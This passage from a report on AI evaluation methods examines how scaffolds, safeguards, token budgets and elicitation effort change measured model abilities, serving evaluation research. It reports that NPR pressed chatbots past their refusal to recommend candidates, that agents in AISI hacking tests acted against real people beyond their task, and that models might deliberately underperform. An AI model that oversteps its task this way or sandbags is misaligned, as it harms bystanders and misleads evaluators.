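The usefulness of the nonprofit's check also depends on the number of questions. If the safeguards on the website cut Claude's error rate from one in three to one in six, an evaluator who put 100 questions to each version would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 questions each, the chance would be about one in four at best, and the two versions would usually look comparable even though one makes errors twice as often.

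Outside researchers often run into this problem. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,000 of their 2,400 answers through an API, with web search on, and warned that voters might see something different. Meta offered no comparable interface, so they typed the other 400 questions into its chatbot by hand. That made Meta's result closer to what a voter would see, but weakened the comparison with the other five. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, has complained that API access doesn't allow fully realistic investigations. Developers' own figures can have the same gap. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time in simulated conversations with people trying to manipulate an election. It added that the deployed models have extra monitoring and a system prompt (standing instructions), which suggests that the scores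 describe the models without them.

NPR also ran its own test, and the disagreement over it was about what the test needed to show. Its reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were "in a hurry" and pressed them over two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. OpenAI replied that the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that if the chatbots have a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time".

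OpenAI and Ahmed could both be right. OpenAI was defending a claim about ordinary use, and a handful of deliberately persistent conversations is very weak evidence against such a claim. Ahmed was applying the standard for misuse, under which a single success by a realistic user is enough, and a voter in a hurry is a very realistic user. Whether this stricter standard should apply is a matter of policy, because a list of candidates isn't a dangerous ability.

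A developer has to know what ordinary use is to support a claim about it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, and that people were much more likely to ask for help with deciding in lower-profile contests such as judicial races. A test plan weighted by the earlier week would have given elections about a tenth of their Election Day share.

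### What official documents and companies ask for

The most detailed official requirements are in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

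For safeguards, the Code does call for more than one configuration. Companies that sign it must report a comparison of the risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited". Bowen and colleagues had welcomed similar wording in a draft. But the comparison is of risks, not necessarily of scores on the same test, so a company might try to comply by measuring the risk in one configuration and estimating it in the other. Signatories must also give enough outside evaluators access to both the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest protections, unless the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe.

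The Code's appendix on elicitation sets two minimum standards. Testers have to match what realistic misusers could draw out of the model and also match the model's expected use, for instance with equivalent scaffolds and tools. A single configuration will rarely meet both standards, since a determined attacker and an ordinary customer set a model up differently. The European Commission cites this appendix as one of the places where the Code covers models that act as agents.

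The Code is less strict about varying test conditions for its own sake. It lists "re-running model evaluations multiple times under different conditions and in different environments" as one way a company "may" show that its results are sound, and it doesn't set a number of scaffolds. But companies must report how scores compare "across the evaluation settings", which would make it harder to run five setups and publish only the most flattering result.

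In the United States, NIST's draft guide to benchmark evaluations only recommends practices, so it can't oblige anyone to run a second configuration. The international network's guide, which lists settings to record, is also only advice. A good record of the settings lets a reader see which claim a test could support, even if the evaluator ran only one configuration.

Companies' own frameworks have left more to judgement. Barnett and Thiergart summarised the safety plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2024. Under all three, testers identify how a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, try to get the model to do them, and take action if it succeeds. None of these steps requires a second configuration. A model that fails every task is presumed safe, so the reliability of that conclusion depends heavily on how hard the testers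 tried to get the model to succeed.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers list and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. The halt would be drastic, since they argue that nobody can yet justify some of the assumptions. The list would be useful even without a halt, because a developer would have to write down which users and uses its configurations represent.

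Practice has varied more than the plans did. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, Google had published dangerous-ability results only for the protected version of Gemini 1.5, while Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without reporting how well the protected ones held up. OpenAI had reported both for o1. By 2026 Anthropic was also reporting both, at least in its influence-operation test.

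The table sets out what each claim requires of the evaluator.

| Claim | Configurations needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The product is safe as sold | The product exactly as customers get it, run repeatedly | More failures in that product than the company had said it would accept |
| This model is abler than that one, whatever the scaffold | Both models in the same set of scaffolds, with safeguards off or rarely triggered | The other model reliably wins in a scaffold that buyers might use |
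| No realistic user could get a dangerous ability out of it | The unprotected model with the best tools, prompts and training such a user could afford; if it shows the ability, the protected version under attack as well | One genuine success with the protected version, by means within that user's reach |
| It behaves acceptably across the ways people will use it | A sample of expected uses, updated as use changes | Too many failures overall, or in any one use that matters |

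## Varying the scaffold in tests of ability

A buyer comparing two models and a government worried about hackers both need to know what a model can do in scaffolds other than the one it was tested in. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary work, such as fixing software or answering research questions, rather than from tests of dangerous abilities. But agents that hack run on the same kinds of scaffold, so the findings are a reasonable guide to how tests of dangerous abilities can go wrong.

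### Four kinds of scaffold

Simple agents use the loop from the hacking example, a design that researchers call ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model can change course as soon as it learns something unexpected. It can also wander, because it relies only on its own judgement to detect when it is repeating itself or has strayed from the question.

In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without using any tools. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with tools. The plan can keep the model on track, but the model writes it before seeing any files or web pages. The plan can also leave out details of the task. If the task requires a number rounded to two decimals and the plan doesn't mention this, the executor may find the right number and still fail an exact-match grader.

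The quality of the plan can greatly affect the score. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, gave a mid-sized open model the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. The model fixed 42.8% of them without a plan, 48.2% after writing its own plan, and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a stronger model writes the plan, as in the last case, the score partly measures the stronger model's ability.

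In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, the planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out and submits an answer, and the rater accepts or rejects it. If the rater rejects the answer, it gives a reason and the planner revises the list. A good rater catches mistakes that a single loop would have submitted, but a poor one accepts a wrong answer or keeps rejecting a right one until the budget runs out.

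Developers also offer their own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. According to Thangarajah and colleagues, Claude Code has a planning phase, is closed-source and is closely tied to Anthropic's models. Mini-swe-agent, at the other extreme, is about 100 lines of code that give the model a command line and little else. A model may do best in its developer's own agent, because the developer can train it there, but outside evaluators can't see everything that agent does.

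Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-swe-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. It warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks overfitting to the test. On SWE-bench Verified, it reports that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### The same questions in three scaffolds

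Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran one of the most careful comparisons so far. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace gave 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) to five models in three scaffolds: a single loop, a planner-actor-rater and a planner-then-executor. Each model attempted each question three times in each scaffold, and Starace registered the predictions in advance.

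On the easier questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 4 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 for Claude Opus 4.7. It was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, because the planner-then-executor scaffold halved its score. These are the results on the harder questions:

| Model | Single loop | Planner-actor-rater | Planner then executor | Gap in points | Gap without attempts lost to an interface error |
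|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

No scaffold was best for every model. The Claude models did best with the planner-actor-rater, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 did best with the planner-then-executor. With lost attempts excluded, a different model came first in each scaffold: GPT-5.5 in the single loop, Opus in the planner-actor-rater and Gemini in the planner-then-executor. Some of those leads are small enough to be due to chance.

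Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds, excluding lost attempts, fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It didn't hold on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap.

That 28-point gap is the study's headline result, but it depends on how one counts attempts lost to a software error. Partway through the study, Anthropic's interface began to return an error code that the testing software couldn't read. The error ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts with the planner-actor-rater and none in the single loop, which used a different web tool. The gap is 14 points if the lost attempts count as failures and 28 if they are left out. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which is probably wrong.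 The error arose after the software had cut earlier web pages out of a long conversation, and long conversations tend to come from hard questions. The true gap is therefore likely to lie between the two figures.

The single loop also had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds both had the same web search tool and text editor instead. Comparing either with the single loop therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, as Starace acknowledges. Opus's scores on the two scaffolds with the same tools differed by only 4 points, or about 1 without the lost attempts, so most of the 28 points may have come from the tools. For other models, the order of the steps clearly mattered. Haiku scored at least 20 points higher with the planner-actor-rater than with the planner-then-executor, and Gemini scored 11 points lower.

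Starace had also planned to run the models with reasoning switched on, but switched it off to control costs. A model that reasons at length before it acts may already do some of what a planner does, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 348 never finished, all by Claude models. The Gemini and GPT-5.5 results are complete, so they are safer to rely on.

Even so, gaps of this size make it risky to compare scores from different scaffolds, or from scaffolds that testers put different amounts of work into. According to Starace, for example, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI can complete, and less on the others. METR treats its results as reasonable lower bounds.

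### Equal scores, different failures

A scaffold can also change which tasks a model fails without changing its score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on CORE-Bench, where the agent has to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a result. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode. It failed seven tasks in each scaffold but only one task in both, so the results differed on 12 tasks.

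In the drug survey, the two species tended to miss the same harms. Here the misses overlap about as much as they would if they were independent, but this is weaker evidence for using a second scaffold than it looks, because two runs in the *same* scaffold would also disagree on some tasks. If Opus had the same 82% chance of solving every task, two runs would disagree on between 11 and 12 tasks on average. The true figure is probably lower because real tasks differ in difficulty, but Nadgir and colleagues didn't repeat any runs with Opus. Opus also had extended reasoning switched on in OpenCode and off in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold wasn't the only difference.

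The reasons for the failures are better evidence that the scaffolds mattered, because they differed between scaffolds in a way that chance alone is unlikely to explain. Nadgir and colleagues classified all 56 failures in their scaffold comparisons, which covered three models. CORE-Agent accounted for 14 of the 18 cases in which the agent computed or reported the wrong quantity. OpenCode accounted for all six failures to install the software that a paper's code needed, and for eight of the 14 cases in which the agent ran out of time while trying one fix after another.

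Transcripts from one task show how this happens. The links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model fixed a technical fault, got the original code running, and passed. Opus 4.6 computed the correct answer in Claude Code, but time ran out before the scaffold collected it, so the run was recorded as a failure.

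The CORE-Agent scaffold also raised one model's score and lowered another's. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, compared with 92% in Claude Code and 82% in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 solved only 51% in CORE-Agent, compared with 95% in Codex CLI at the same reasoning setting. An evaluator who had chosen CORE-Agent because it worked well for Opus would have badly underestimated GPT-5.4.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models did better in the SeeAct scaffold. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on an earlier version of CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

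Kapoor and colleagues dropped one of the specialised scaffolds from their analysis because its worked examples included questions from the test itself. The scaffold came with the official version of a customer-service benchmark, and they discovered the problem only after paying for the runs. In a test of a dangerous ability, such a leak would have caused a false alarm. Evaluators have to check every scaffold they add for mistakes.

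### Models trained in one scaffold

Training can make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Many open models learn to fix software from records of successful runs, and most of the public records come from one scaffold, OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four open models trained to fix software in four scaffolds. Two of the models had been trained on OpenHands records and two in other ways. They also tested two of the base models, which lacked this extra training. Some of the OpenHands scores are those reported by the models' developers.

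| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base model) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 50.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-30B (base model) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 35.8% |

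Every trained model did much worse in at least one unfamiliar scaffold. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't read. In most runs it never managed a single action, so the score gives almost no information about whether the model can fix software.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training caused the divergence, because the trained models' scores varied by more points than the base models' scores. But the base models had lower scores and so fewer points to lose. One of them, Qwen3-32B, fell from 29% to 8%, a larger proportional loss than in three of the four trained models. Training probably creates some dependence on a scaffold, as the unreadable tool requests show, but a bare scaffold seems to be hard for any model of this size.

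Training on more varied data didn't solve the problem. Nex-N1 was trained on records in several formats and did equally well in OpenHands and Claude Code, but it lost about half its score in OpenCode and more in mini-swe-agent. The four models are small by current standards, and the largest commercial models may adapt more easily. But if a developer trains a model mainly in the developer's own agent, an outside evaluator who uses a different scaffold may underestimate the model's ability.

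Some scaffolds fail more obviously. Thangarajah and colleagues also tried to run their own model in Codex CLI, using a program that translated between the two. Every request appeared to succeed, but the agent froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced nothing. They left it out of the results. An automated test might have recorded a score of zero if nobody read the transcripts.

### Studies that found small effects

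Other studies suggest that the choice of scaffold hardly changes the score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. (A breakdown of failures in the same paper gives slightly lower counts, which would widen the largest gap from 8 points to 10.)

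The scaffolds differed far more in how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) they used. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although it took only slightly more turns. Part of this gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens.

Two features of the design make the small gaps in pass rate less reassuring. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same standing instructions and the same set of working guides, which removed one of the main ways scaffolds differ. With 50 tasks and one run per task, the study also could not rule out a true gap of up to 18 points between Goose and OpenCode for MiniMax.

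The scaffolds also differed by type of task and type of failure. On tasks that required writing software from scratch, OpenHands succeeded in 69% of runs and the other two in 38%, though these figures cover only eight tasks with each model. OpenHands also failed 14 times by settling on a plausible but wrong solution, a failure that Vats and Golev never recorded in the other two scaffolds.

*General Agent Evaluation* introduced Exgentic, an IBM system that can run any general-purpose agent on many different benchmarks. The paper combined five agents with three models on six benchmarks. The choice of model accounted for 85 times as much of the variation in results as the choice of agent. WisPaper (2026), a summary of the paper, puts the shares at 28.2% for the model and 0.6% for the agent scaffold. That ratio is only 47, so the two figures may come from different versions of the analysis, but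 the average effect of the scaffold is tiny in both.

The project's own blog post, *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, gives a more cautious account. According to the post, the model explains most of the results, but one scaffold feature, a step that narrows a long list of tools to the relevant ones, helped every model tested and made some failing configurations usable.

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used public leaderboards to estimate how much of the variation in ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Most models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are listed with only one scaffold, so nobody can tell how much the scaffold contributed to their scores. Bulut therefore separately analysed the 35 entries in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare. In these entries, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular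 pairing of the two for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with better data, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. Using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did, after controlling for the benchmark and the price of each run. The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard mostly compares specialised scaffolds with a general-purpose one, which makes large differences likely, while Exgentic compares general-purpose agents with one another. Gundlach and colleagues also asked how well an agent performs for its price, and scaffolds differ greatly in cost. Their method had to separate each scaffold's effect from its benchmark's, which is difficult because most of the scaffolds ran on only one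 benchmark.

### How a small average can hide large effects

A scaffold's average effect across models can hide large effects on individual models. If a new scaffold raises one model's score from 40% to 60% and lowers another's from 60% to 40%, the average effect is zero even though each score moved by 20 points. Gundlach and colleagues saw something like this on GAIA, where switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one improved some models' results and worsened others'. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the specialised scaffold helped the models fairly uniformly, so the average was a better guide to its effect on each model.

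A factor can also account for a small share of the variation just because another factor varies a lot. In the single loop, Starace's five models ranged from 31% to 76% on the harder questions, and that 45-point spread makes the 17 points that Gemini gained from a better scaffold look minor. The 17 points might still matter to an evaluator deciding whether to approve Gemini's release, who has only Gemini to test and doesn't need to know how far apart Haiku and GPT-5.5 are.

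Bulut's figures show the same thing. The pairing of model and scaffold accounted for only 5% of the variation on SWE-bench Verified. But if a model would otherwise solve a task half the time, a typical pairing effect of that size raises its chance of success to about 64% or lowers it to about 36%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result in the comparison (53%) with an agent from the software company EPAM, while GPT-4o had one of its worst with the same agent (26%, compared with 38–39% in two other scaffolds). The 5% includes some chance variation and some unrecorded differences between entries, so the true interaction is probably smaller.

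Bulut's method can't detect another kind of interaction, because it assumes that the tasks keep the same order of difficulty in every scaffold. If scaffold A enables a model to solve tasks 1 to 5 and scaffold B enables it to solve tasks 6 to 10, the method treats the two as equal. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), an analysis of 30,859 runs from two collections of benchmarks, found that the choice of scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score.

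Which of these effects matters depends on the claim. For a ranking of models, only interactions that change the order matter. For a claim about misuse, a scaffold with a low average score can still be worth running if it reveals a dangerous ability that other scaffolds don't.

### Five scaffolds or five attempts?

The best illustration of how much several scaffolds can add is a comparison using an older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading open-source agents, all running GPT-4o, on 300 real software problems. The best agent solved 147 problems. Together the five solved 184, but all five solved only 52 of these. Hao and colleagues concluded that the 37 problems solved only by the other agents were within the model's ability, and that better scaffolds could enable it to solve them.

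They don't mention any repeated runs, however, and running the best scaffold five times might have solved as many problems. Suppose it always solves 110 of them and solves each of another 74 half the time. A single run would then solve 147 on average, and five runs together would solve about 182, almost exactly as many as the five different scaffolds did. The small overlap is harder to explain by chance variation between runs, because all five runs would solve about 112 of the same problems. But the other four agents were weaker, solving between 102 and 119 problems each, which would also shrink the overlap.

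To find out whether the variety of scaffolds adds anything, an evaluator has to compare five scaffolds with five repeats of one:

1. Choose the best single scaffold, using tasks that won't be part of the comparison.
2. Run that scaffold five times on the test tasks, and run five different scaffolds once each, with the same total spending for both sets.
3. Read the transcripts of the successes and remove any that came from a loophole or a leaked answer.
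4. Count the tasks that each set solved at least once.
5. Repeat the comparison, or redraw it from a larger pool of runs, to see how much the two counts vary by chance.

Which scaffold performs better can depend on whether they are compared at equal spending. In the trial by Vats and Golev, one pass through the tasks in OpenCode used about as many tokens as 40 passes in Goose. An evaluator who ran each once would learn something about them, but not which was the better use of the money.

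Repeats work well when the first scaffold gives the model some chance of success. If the model succeeds in 30% of attempts, five attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Repeats are useless when the scaffold leaves the model no chance, as OpenCode did in most of SWE-Lego's runs. One run in a different scaffold is then more useful than any number of repeats, though repairing the first scaffold might take even less work.

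Several of the studies above have the data for at least part of this comparison.

| Study | Runs per task in each scaffold | Could the data compare scaffolds with repeats? |
|---|---|---|
| Starace | 3 | Yes: one attempt in each of three scaffolds against three attempts in one. The data are complete for Gemini and GPT-5.5 |
| Bulut (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Usually 5 | Yes, for models that ran in several scaffolds |
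| Nadgir and colleagues | 1, plus 5 more in Codex CLI for some models | Barely, because Codex CLI already solved nearly every task |
| Vats and Golev | 1 | No |
| Thangarajah and colleagues | 1 | No |
| Hao and colleagues | No repeats mentioned | No |

Neither Starace nor Bulut reports how much varying the scaffold helps compared with repeating the same one, though the data to estimate this already exist. Starace's data would allow the most direct test. For each question, someone could check whether Gemini succeeded at least once in its three attempts with the planner-then-executor, and whether it succeeded at least once across one attempt with each of the three scaffolds. The planner-then-executor was Gemini's best and cheapest scaffold, so three attempts with it would be hard to beat.

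The failures in a first set of repeats can help an evaluator decide whether to run more attempts or change the scaffold. If a model fails the same task every time because a tool request is unreadable or the scaffold drops an essential file, more attempts won't help, and the evaluator should fix the scaffold or try another. If it fails in a different way each time and sometimes comes close, more attempts in the same scaffold are likely to be more useful than changing it.

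## Varying how hard the model is pushed

An evaluator can bring out more of what a model can do by changing the scaffold, rewording the prompt, allowing more tokens or attempts, or training the model further. Most of these steps make the test more expensive, so the evaluator has to decide how far to go before treating a failure as evidence that the model can't do the task.

### Why a test of ability gives a lower bound

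One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded if allowed ten more commands. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testing can't give an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the best a model can do.

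The main example is an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. In the original version of a hacking benchmark, it exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw. With Project Naptime, a scaffold that Google researchers built later, it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model achieves with better elicitation, was at least 66 percentage points.

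Nobody can show that an ability is absent under every possible setup. An evaluator can defend a narrower claim, that a particular kind of user with a particular budget couldn't get the ability out of the model. That claim needs support on four points:

- **Access.** The testers had advantages that the user lacks, such as a version without safety training. If the developer publishes the model for download, attackers have nearly the same access as the testers.
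- **Cause of failure.** The testers read the failed runs and found that the model itself got stuck, with working tools and budget to spare.
- **Budget.** The score had stopped rising by the time the budget reached what the user could spend, or was rising too slowly to matter.
- **Number of attempts.** Five failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that succeeds up to 45% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 5% takes 59 failures in a row.

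The last point matters in practice. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, an evaluator who made one attempt would have had a 70% chance of missing the ability. All four points also assume that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. If it is, an ability could look absent at any budget.

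Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that evaluations in 2024 were missing some of the models' abilities. Much of the work since then has measured how much a test misses when it stops early.

### From a better prompt to further training

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common elicitation techniques. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. This section describes them roughly in order of the resources they require.

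**Prompt wording** takes almost no effort to change. Testers can tell the model to split the task into parts, or simply to keep working. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to train a small model. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff (joelbkr), reports that some leading agents stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. Raising the time limit does not help a model that stops well before reaching it.

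**Tools** such as a command line or a web browser are also easy to add, but they can create new risks. AISI gave agents internet access in a hacking test because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people, which was outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access and set up live monitoring.

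**Reasoning effort** controls how much a model works through a problem in text before it acts or answers. The highest setting isn't always the best. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studies these settings with a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, the level at which accuracy on one of its benchmarks reportedly peaks.

**The token limit** sets how long the model can keep working on a task. Raising it takes no skill, but it adds to the cost of every task and every repeat.

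**Repeated attempts** can take place within one long run, if the model may submit several answers, or in separate runs that each start afresh. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing further answers within a run raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. Splitting a fixed budget into ten separate runs raised the share of expert exam questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%, but added only about 3 points on mathematics and software repair. Three of the newer models did worse at mathematics with ten short runs than with one long one, because each short run ended too soon.

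**Multi-agent setups** have several copies of a model criticise one another or debate a problem. They take work to build, and every copy uses tokens. As with scaffolds, a fair comparison with a single agent needs both to use the same total number of tokens.

**Fine-tuning**, or further training on examples of the task, is usually the most demanding option. It requires access to the model's weights or a training service, suitable data, and tight security for the more dangerous model that results. It is also limited because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can train a model on examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

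### What larger token limits revealed

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. All of them ran in the same simple loop and had to summarise earlier work when a conversation grew long. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs it was told after every answer whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it wasn't. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, except on the medical benchmark, which awarded partial credit.

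| Benchmark | Highest usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
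| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the most generous limits in use. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task. The longest is 3.3 hours, but the median is 15 minutes, so most tasks probably end far short of 7.3 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that raising the limit to 10 million improved performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%.

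Giving credit when any of the model's answers is correct also affects the scores. This rule suits hacking, because an attacker can see whether a password works. It suits exam questions less well, because a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of a dozen guesses is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger limit added 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 8.3 when it wasn't. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

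On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual limit. They may have lacked the medical knowledge, but the scaffold or the grader could also have held the scores down, and the study can't separate these explanations. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. According to AISI, older models often levelled off because they lost track of what they had done and couldn't recover from mistakes, so more tokens mostly added cost. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models task by task and found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving the tasks within their reach in a larger share of runs. The newer models also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks compared, which included a set of hacking tasks.

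This pattern isn't universal. Once models had started to solve tasks, newer models' scores rose clearly faster with budget than older models' scores on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. On the other three, the rate of increase showed little relation to release date. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Even so, evaluators who compare model generations at one small budget will often underestimate the progress between them.

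Readers of published scores often can't check for this problem. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results or rules for the benchmarks in their study, and 42 of them gave no token limit.

### Hacking tests with more tokens

Hacking tests provide some of the clearest evidence that small budgets cause testers to miss failures. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, each reran some of their private tests with much larger token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each gain cost more than the last. Even at the 50-million limit, runs cost only about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

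AISI cautioned that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely. But the wider study by McFadyen and colleagues supports the main point. It used results from ten models on 71 of the institute's hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

The effect is larger for long tasks. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

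AISI also estimates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the strongest models in its analysis, the limit was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in this limit was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that tracked progress only at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated both what the models could do and how quickly they were improving.

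### AISI's protocol for elicitation

AISI published its protocol in July 2025 to make its elicitation experiments more comparable and easier to repeat. Applied to a hacking test, its main steps look like this:

1. **Set a baseline.** Run the model with a plain prompt and a basic scaffold, so that there is something to compare improvements with.
2. **Run a pilot.** Try the planned changes on a few tasks to find faults and see how much the results vary, before paying for the full experiment.
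3. **Hold tasks back.** Tune the prompts and tools on one set of tasks and take the final score from another.
4. **Fix gross failures.** Read the transcripts and repair anything that stops the model from working, such as a tool that always returns an error.
5. **Match the effort to an attacker.** Decide how much skill, subject knowledge and computing power the attacker would have, and elicit accordingly.

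The protocol also asks researchers to record techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't waste time repeating them.

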